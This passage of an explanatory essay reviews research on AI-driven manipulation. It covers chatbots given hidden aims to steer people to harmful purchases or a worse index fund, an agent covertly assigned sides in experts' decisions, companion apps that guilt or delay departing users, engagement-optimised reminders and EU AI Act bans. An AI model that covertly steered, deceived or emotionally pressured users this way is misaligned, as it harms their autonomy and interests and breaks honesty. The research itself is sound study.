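Most of these tests of personalisation measured opinions, ratings or feelings, whereas a nudge is meant to change what someone does. The petition experiments show why this matters. If researchers had judged the eight strategies only by their effect on attitudes, they would have recommended factual arguments to a campaign that wanted signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues list personalised versus generic messages among the comparisons that researchers need to repeat with real behaviour. None of the experiments described here has compared a personalised chatbot with a generic one on an action outside the chat. The trials of adaptive health messages did measure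 steps and doses, but their systems chose among prewritten texts.

Personal information could matter more for changing what people do than for changing their opinions. A chatbot told that a patient puts the children to bed at six can suggest exercising at seven, which may help more than another argument about stiff joints. But personal information could also matter less for action, since all eight strategies in the petition study worked and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Getting people to talk to the chatbot at all may matter more than what it says.

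A direct test would have to be large. Suppose 40% of people sign a petition after talking to a generic chatbot and 42% after talking to a personalised one. Researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, according to the formula used to estimate two years for comparing two shoulder messages. The second petition experiment had 9,950 people in total.

These studies also paid participants to talk to a chatbot, and some received a bonus for coming back every day. A patient at home can close the app after one sentence. Personal information might make its largest difference by giving that patient a reason to keep reading, but an experiment that pays people to stay can't detect this. The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, a third of the shoulder patient's programme.

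## Experiments and surveys on hidden influence and disclosure

The operator of the switched shoulder app secretly rewards it for renewed subscriptions instead of completed sessions. In several experiments, researchers gave a chatbot a secret aim of this kind and measured the effect on people's choices. In others, people were told about the influence, which should reduce the harm if it comes from concealment, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue.

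### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed three imaginary problems with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the others with emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget and one with a subscription that would eventually break the budget. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

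The neutral chatbot had instructions to serve the user. A second chatbot secretly aimed to steer the user to one harmful option. That option earned it 100 points, another harmful option earned 50, and the good option earned none. A third chatbot had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three received the user's personality traits, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of giving a chatbot personal information.

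| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures in the table come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful switches in purchases with the first two chatbots, but only the table's figures fit the overall rate of 49.4% that the paper reports.

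Giving the chatbot a hidden aim was enough to double the rate at which people switched to harmful options in purchasing decisions and triple it in decisions about emotional problems. Adding a list of manipulation tactics had no detectable further effect, so an operator with bad intentions would not need expertise in manipulation. The neutral chatbot did little to help shoppers, who switched to a harmful option almost as often as to the good one.

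Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. In written feedback about the purchases, 13.2% of those who had talked to the second chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those who had talked to the third. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions without mentioning them. Still, between 76% and 87% of each group found its manipulative chatbot helpful.

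The choices were hypothetical and cost participants nothing. A real buyer could search for the fitness tracker and find nothing about it, and would have more reason to search because their own money would be at stake.

### Manipulative tactics do not predict success

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. A control group read one-sided information on cards. Two other groups talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one group, the model had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. For the other, it had instructions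 to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model had only the covert goal and no such instructions.

Using the tactics more often did not reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly, although one used the tactics more than three times as often. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen beliefs that people already leaned towards. On supplements, they helped it reverse people's preferences, but neither version clearly affected whether people would give up part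 of a bonus for a trial pack. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

Akbulut and colleagues, like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, count attempts at manipulation as harmful in themselves, which is a good reason for developers to measure them. But removing every appeal to guilt would not show that a model had become less influential.

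Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a question, such as whether mental health apps help, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting paid products, in some it had a benevolent one, and in the rest it had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices, from 0 to 100.

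The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which account for only 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

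In their analysis of the detection methods, Shen and colleagues measured how much people's views changed and ignored the direction. Someone who moved away from the chatbot's view therefore counted the same as someone who adopted it, so the result is weaker evidence about successful manipulation than it first appears. It is still consistent with the other two studies. A chatbot can pursue a hidden aim by listing the true advantages of one option and leaving out the drawbacks, and a filter that looks for guilt trips would not flag the list.

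### A disclosed conflict of interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether it helps to tell people that an adviser has an interest in their choice. Participants decided how much of their income in an investment game to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and the result determined their real pay. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final pot, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. For someone who pays in x each period, the final pot is proportional to

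(x − 2) × 0.91 with fund A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with fund B.

A person who invests 50 gets 43.68 from A and 42.68 from B. A person who invests 100 gets 89.18 from A and 91.18 from B. The index multiplies both results by the same factor, so however the market performs, A is better for anyone who invests 66 or less and B is better for anyone who invests more. Each person therefore had a right answer, whereas most nudges concern choices on which sensible people differ.

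The experiment had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 chose funds while the others played banks or advisers. For each investor, a random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, was instructed to steer people subtly and never admit that it was committed to one fund. It could give honest advice, since the same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus from their choice.

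Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person on commission, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

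When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure improved the result by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Disclosure may have helped a little, but it did not come close to undoing the 29-point loss.

The disclosure was vague, as investors did not know which of the two funds earned the bank its bonus. The disclosed version also put the bank's name on the chatbot, which may have raised trust while the conflict of interest lowered it. A blunter notice, such as "this chatbot's owner earns money if you choose fund A", might do better, though in another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues (cited by Greubel and colleagues), explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's ability to sell sponsored products.

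Among those who invested enough for B to be the better fund, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted A. The University of Bayreuth, where the researchers work, presents this in its press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) as evidence that AI can mislead financially capable people. The group did score higher on financial literacy, but many of its members may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happens to be the right choice for large investments. People who chose that way would have had little basis for disagreeing with a chatbot that explained the other fee.

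Among people who invested less, 28.1% chose correctly on their own, and between 74% and 86% did so when the same chatbots promoted the right fund. Averaged over good and bad advice, investors did about as well with the chatbots as without them, because a random draw made the two equally likely. A bank that earns more from the worse fund would not choose at random which fund to promote.

### Advice that experts did not mention

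Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. The underlying study, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption on 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Participants used Anthropic's coding agent to work out whether an advice programme had helped a fictional group of farms. They had to make four decisions with two defensible answers each, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Each time, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and participants did not know that it had an assigned side.

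Participants sided with the agent on the four analytical decisions 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people and that nobody suspected the coin flip.

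KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. Many participants probably had no opinion yet, so the 86% does not show how often the agent changed people's minds. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A better measure of persuasion is how often participants switched when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed. They did so in 60% of these cases, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them.

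Going along with the agent was also reasonable, since both answers were defensible and the agent did competent work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of the analyses done with the agent contained serious errors, compared with 55% of those done without it.

The missing acknowledgements are harder to interpret. An analyst who has to justify a statistical method will naturally give reasons for it, and need not say who first suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But people sometimes deny influences that experimenters can demonstrate. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties with manipulated list prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional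 judgement.

These results suggest that reading a general notice about an influence is not enough to help people guard against it. To correct for biased advice, people need to know the direction of the bias and have another way to judge the question. The analysts had the skills to judge it but did not know that the agent had been assigned a side. The investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which way it leaned, and more than a third of people could not work out the better fund unaided. A shoulder patient who reads that the app "may receive commercial benefits" is in much the same position as these investors.

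KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest the agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's own view before giving its own. With the first approach, the shoulder patient might get a message that gives the case for resting tonight as well as the case for exercising.

### Nudges that still work when announced

Experiments on ordinary nudges have also found that disclosure often changes little, and researchers in that field usually welcome this. Yeung expected that a sign explaining why the healthy food was at the front of a cafeteria would weaken the nudge. Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016), in *Nudging healthy food choices*, ran a very similar test in railway station snack shops. One shop moved healthy products next to the till, another did the same and told customers why, and a third changed nothing. Both of the rearranged shops sold more healthy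 products, and the explanation did not noticeably reduce the effect. But there was only one shop of each kind, so differences between their customers could have hidden a small change.

In a laboratory experiment, Bruns and colleagues (2018, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*) raised contributions to climate protection by suggesting a default amount. They told some participants that the default might influence them, some what its purpose was, and some both. None of these disclosures significantly weakened the effect.

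In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the instructions that people leave for their medical care in case they become too ill to speak for themselves. Participants filled in a hypothetical form with one answer already ticked. The researchers told some participants about this default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still affected their answers.

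All three studies gave everyone the same fixed nudge, which a sentence or two could explain completely. An honest notice about a learning system would have to cover messages the system has not chosen yet. The closest test of a personalised message is by Matz and colleagues, whose tailored adverts worked about as well when people knew about the tailoring.

### Which influence people accept

People who approve of an influence have no reason to resist it once they learn about it. For *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021), Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States. Most people accepted personalised entertainment, but people in all three countries objected to personalised political campaigning, and those in Germany and Britain also objected to personalised news. These views hardly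 varied with people's politics.

The survey also found that between 64% and 75% of respondents in each country liked personalised services more than the data collection that makes them possible. This matters for health apps because a patient may welcome a well-timed reminder but object to the collection of the sleep data it relies on. Two later studies had similar results. PRISM-X participants were less comfortable with inferred data. Shen and colleagues' participants, most of whom used AI frequently or daily, trusted it for information but were warier of sharing personal details with it or relying on its advice.

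Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, found that Americans considered the same kind of nudge more ethical when it served a policy they favoured or came from a politician they supported. Liberals and conservatives no longer differed when the description mentioned neither a policy nor a politician. Answers to a survey about whether nudging is acceptable in general may therefore depend mostly on which nudges and nudgers respondents have in mind.

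### Telling agreement from failed protection

When a nudge works as well after disclosure as before, people may agree with it, or the disclosure may have failed to protect them. Sales figures and choices look the same in both cases, so researchers need independent evidence of what people want.

| Experiment | Effect after disclosure | Could agreement explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy snacks next to the till | Remained | Yes, many customers want to eat better |
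| Default contribution to climate protection | Remained | Yes, for people who share the aim |
| Default on a medical form | Remained | Partly, but a lasting preference should not depend on which answer is already ticked |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund | Remained | No, because the fund paid investors less in every case |

The index-fund experiment gives the clearest answer because the researchers could calculate what was best for each investor. Designers of a health app can rarely do this for patients, but they could reverse the nudge for some of them, as the coin flips did for the analysts. Suppose 55 out of 100 patients exercise after an announced message in favour of exercise, and 25 out of 100 similar patients exercise after an announced message in favour of rest. Then about 30 patients in 100 do whatever the app encourages. They can't all be acting on a settled view about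 exercise. They may be trusting the app, which is reasonable if it serves their recovery, but the investors also trusted their chatbot, so trust alone doesn't show that the app serves the patients.

Researchers could also ask patients about their goals before the nudge begins, and make it easy to switch off afterwards. If patients who said they wanted to finish the programme read about the reminders, leave them on and exercise more, the most likely explanation is that they agree with being reminded. The app that was switched to aim for renewals would need a different check. Its notice has not worked if patients with healed shoulders read that the app earns money from renewals, renew anyway and then ask for refunds.

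## Observations of apps that try to keep people engaged

Many companies openly judge their apps by engagement, meaning how often and how long people use them. Engagement is easy to count, brings in money from subscriptions or adverts, and seems a reasonable proxy for benefit, since people tend to drop things that don't help them. A company can therefore end up pursuing renewals without secretly changing its app's reward.

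Suppose the company behind the shoulder app tests two versions on 100 patients each, at £10 a month. With the first version, 80 patients recover and cancel after three months, and 20 give up after one. The company sells 260 months of subscriptions for £2,600. With the second version, 50 patients recover and cancel after four months. Another 30 don't recover but keep paying for six months, hoping that they will, and 20 give up after one. The company sells 400 months for £4,000. The second version looks better on engagement and earns 54% more, although 30 fewer patients recover. A company that looked only at its usage figures would choose the second version without intending any harm.

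### What it means when someone leaves

Three patients who delete a physiotherapy app in week ten leave identical records. One has recovered, one gave up because the exercises hurt, and one decided that the last bit of recovery wasn't worth more evenings of exercise. The first needs nothing, the second needs a physiotherapist, and the third should be left alone. A system that learns from engagement will try to bring back all three, and will count the third patient's return as a success even if that patient came back out of guilt.

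Continued use is also an ambiguous sign of whether people like an app. In the month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want a warm chatbot more while liking it less.

The same problem arises with a single missed response. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, been confused, had side effects or deliberately refused the dose. Another reminder helps someone who forgot but only pressures someone who refused. The paper proposes systems that work out the reason from sensors, a long-term memory of the person and a model of how that person responds to help. These systems would need far more personal data than a reminder does. Asking "Did you mean to skip it?" would need much less, though a confused person may not be able to answer.

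### Duolingo's reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo once picked its daily practice reminders at random from a pool of prewritten messages. In 2019 its engineers built a bandit algorithm to pick them instead, and Yancey and Settles published it the following year in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. Duolingo also released data on 200 million reminders, including which message each learner got and whether they completed a lesson within two hours.

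"Sleeping" refers to messages that are unavailable on some occasions. As Duolingo explains in a blog post, some reminders make sense only for learners who have bet on keeping up their streak of daily practice, and others only on Mondays. This makes success rates misleading, because learners with long streaks tend to do a lesson whatever message they get. Suppose 60% of them do a lesson after a message written for them, and 59% do one after other messages. Suppose also that 20% of learners who get a general message do a lesson, compared with 15% of similar learners who get a different one. The first message has three times the success rate of the second, but it adds only one percentage point, while the second adds five. Duolingo therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

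"Recovering" refers to messages that regain their effect after a rest. The engineers suspected that a reminder is most persuasive when it is new to the learner, and the data confirmed this. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best message and send it repeatedly, so the engineers lowered the score of any message the learner had seen recently. The reduction shrinks with time, following the curve Duolingo uses to model how people forget words.

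For example, suppose message A has a score of 10 and message B a score of 7. Sending A lowers its score by 8, and this penalty halves every four days. Four days later, A's score is 10 − 4 = 6, so B still scores higher if it hasn't been sent. After eight days, A's score is 10 − 2 = 8, and A is the better choice again.

Rotating the wording deals with a message that has grown stale, but not with a learner who is tired of reminders, and it may only delay when that learner turns them off. The algorithm decides which message to send each day, whereas the one in Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, decides whether to send a message at all.

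In the field test, Duolingo could tell within weeks that more learners were completing lessons more often. The company says the algorithm was especially good at bringing back new learners, and that it brought back tens of thousands of them. They were probably a small share of the people who got a reminder, since the company was sending millions of reminders a day.

A completed lesson is closer to the learner's own goal than an opened app, which was the reward in LowSalt4Life 2, but it doesn't show that anyone learned more of the language. Some learners may have done a lesson at six that they would otherwise have done at nine, or picked an easy one to protect a streak. The reward also doesn't measure how the reminder made people feel. In its post, Duolingo supposes that most people have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty in the process". If guilt gets people to practise,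 the algorithm will favour the messages that cause it, and the reward includes no penalty for them.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners, which is a clearer sign that they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets. The share could exceed half in very long conversations.

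They then tested how six popular companion apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- claiming to be hurt or to need the user
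- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- acting as if the user needs permission to leave

The two coders agreed almost perfectly. They found at least one of these tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and had no paid extras at the time, used none.

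The paper's abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. The figures therefore cover only one kind of short, artificial conversation. Real users who talk for longer or choose different characters may get different replies. The average also includes some mild remarks. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might. Replies implying that the user needed permission to leave made up about 5% of the total for the five apps.

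The audit also doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. Character.ai offers characters created by its users, and a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend may cling because that fits the role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something else. The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that business incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app.

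In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 others read a single goodbye and reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

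| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the person go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
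| Claim to need the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, from a baseline of less than one message. The largest effect on time spent was less than a minute and a half.

Much of this extra use was not a sign of interest. In 250 classified conversations where people kept writing, about 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, often as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. Some were annoyed, including one participant who asked, "Are you threatening me?", but an app that counts messages would record these replies as engagement too.

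The experimenters had told participants to say goodbye, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave, and it is hard to say how often the tactics overrode a real decision. However, enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues replicated the effect of hinting that there was more to say. The effect was about as strong after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more.

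Users who feel manipulated may leave for good, but the table suggests that this risk gives companies a reason to avoid only the cruder tactics. Claiming to need the person gained 26 seconds and greatly increased the intention to quit, while the hint gained 82 seconds and did not increase it. In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advises companies to reconsider these tactics, or at least to think about "only using some of them rather than others", but a company that followed the second suggestion would keep the hint.

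De Freitas also told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Participants in his own study did, however, rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though this was not enough to make them want to quit. Noticing the manipulation may still offer some protection. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, curiosity does less to keep people talking when they sense an intention to manipulate them.

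### Conversations that may weaken a person's judgement

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, and a company's logs can cover a far wider range of real use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked for Claude's developer, Anthropic, drew their 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then graded the rest separately for danger to the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions, using the grades none, mild, moderate and severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild and confirming a delusion as severe.

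Of the three dangers, severe potential was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk varied greatly by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the dangers, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so the overall average is a poor guide to what happens when people ask for personal advice.

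In one group of conversations, the chatbot wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. In another, it emphatically confirmed users' suspicions that people were persecuting them, and the users' stories grew more elaborate with each reply. The harm here is harder to define than with the companion apps, which push against a user's stated wish to leave, because users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgement can be reasonable, as it often is with a doctor.

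These rates are rough. The model's grades were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale it could still confuse moderate with severe. Small errors also matter more when counting something rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The first step could also have made the rates too low, because it discarded a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

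The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who showed regret after acting on the chatbot's advice gave one much less often. Ratings can therefore pick up harm that users recognise, but they are a poor guide to harm overall because people who don't realise they have been misled are likely to be satisfied.

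Potentially harmful conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after new Claude models appeared. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The logs don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

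Logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who ends a relationship after the chatbot calls their partner toxic might have ended it anyway, or might have asked a friend who said the same. Because the researchers examined each conversation on its own, they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in that conversation. A person who regrets sending a message the next morning has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials to fill these gaps.

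### Other goals for the system

If engagement is an unreliable proxy, an alternative is to reward lasting benefit. Ding and colleagues want to judge systems by what people can understand, decide and do over time, and Sharma and colleagues suggest training chatbots on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Adding a general concern for users' welfare may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. In 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, choosing the highest-scoring replies made little difference to how often it did so.

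Lasting benefit is slow to measure. The shoulder app could test how high each patient can lift an arm after three months, but this would give one result per patient instead of about 90 daily records of exercise. The company would also have to work out which of about 90 decisions had helped, and many shoulders improve without any app. Patients who left early are the least likely to come back for the test, a problem that also affected the clinical trials. If the company counts only those who return, it will again be measuring the people who stayed.

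A second option is to penalise the system for each interruption, as in Oralytics, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. A patient could set it by saying how many reminders they would put up with to gain one extra exercise session. If the answer is 20, the penalty for each reminder is 1/20 of a session, and the app should send one only if it raises the chance of exercising by more than five percentage points. But people may not know their answer in advance, and one message that makes them feel guilty may bother them more than ten plain ones.

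A company may also set the penalty for sending a message to suit itself. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, describe a system that learned when to send notifications to Twitter users. They were concerned that too many notifications would lead people to turn them off, and they judged the system a success because it improved user retention. Such a system will withhold a message that threatens future use, but it isn't rewarded for sparing people who find the messages unpleasant and stay anyway. For companion apps, a simple rule would be to leave anything that happens after a user says goodbye out of the system's reward. This would remove the reward for delaying people who are leaving, though an app could still try to stop them from saying goodbye.

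The third option is to count independence as success, meaning that the patient keeps working towards the goal without the app. Low use alone doesn't show this, because people also stop using apps they dislike. To check for independence, the shoulder app could pause its reminders for two randomly chosen weeks. A patient who exercises on 80% of days with reminders and 75% without them no longer needs much help, but one who drops to 30% still does. With only 14 days of data, the result could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the test would detect a large drop but miss a modest one. It would also withhold reminders from some patients who rely on them.

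Independence from an app isn't always worth having. Sharma and colleagues point out that people with satellite navigation have lost the skill of navigating by the stars, but are not worse off in any way that matters to their values. Similarly, someone who will take medication for life may be happy to let an app remind them to take it. An app would therefore have to ask people whether they want independence before counting it as success.

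Even with a good measure of benefit, a company that charges a monthly subscription would lose money whenever a patient recovered early. A health service could instead pay a fixed fee for each recovery, but the company would then earn most from patients who heal quickly and have a reason to avoid those whose shoulders heal slowly. The fee would therefore have to be higher for difficult cases, and someone would have to predict how difficult each case will be before treatment starts.

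## Legal limits on manipulative personalisation

A company that earns more when patients recover slowly has little reason to change its app unless the law requires it to. In the European Union, the most direct rule is Article 5 of the 2024 AI Act, which bans a short list of AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

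A 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans, in new points (ba) and (bb), have applied since 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Parliament's press release on the amendment, *AI Act* (2026), describes the law's main provisions as maintained, so points (a) and (b) appear to be unchanged. National market surveillance authorities enforce these two points, and anyone can submit a complaint. No fine or court judgment under either point is widely known. The best guide to their meaning is therefore the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, dated July 2025, though it does not bind the courts.

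### The elements of the ban

Point (a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
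4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act exempts scientific research and the development of products before their release, so researchers may study deceptive chatbots in a laboratory. The exemption for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company therefore can't use it to test a manipulative version of the shoulder app on paying patients.

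The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, but the European Commission does. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, work below awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or a difficult situation. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A technique that people notice can still count if they can't resist it. On this point the law is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

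The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they lead to better human feedback, and Williams and colleagues observed this with simulated users. Manipulation that is merely incidental is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against harm.

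The European Commission's guidelines borrow from consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. An authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to change people's decisions, not that it did. It normally considers the average member of the group that the system affects. This test would work poorly for a chatbot that flatters 2% of its users and answers the rest honestly, because the average user gets good advice. The guidelines therefore allow authorities to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

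Point (b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can qualify as vulnerabilities, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Disability means a long-term impairment, so a patient with a healing shoulder or one who had slept badly probably wouldn't qualify, though both could still rely on point (a).

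Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm accumulates. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission distinguishes from manipulation mainly by its openness. A persuasive system explains its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. A language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree. Physical rehabilitation may also use them if it follows medical standards and the patient gives explicit consent. By contrast, a system manipulates shoppers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers more expensive products when they are most likely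 to buy.

The guidelines also suggest that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at someone else's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides. This makes the distinction less clear, because an honest advert for overpriced shoes is open about its aim but benefits only the seller, while an app that secretly times its reminders may benefit the patient.

### Three cases

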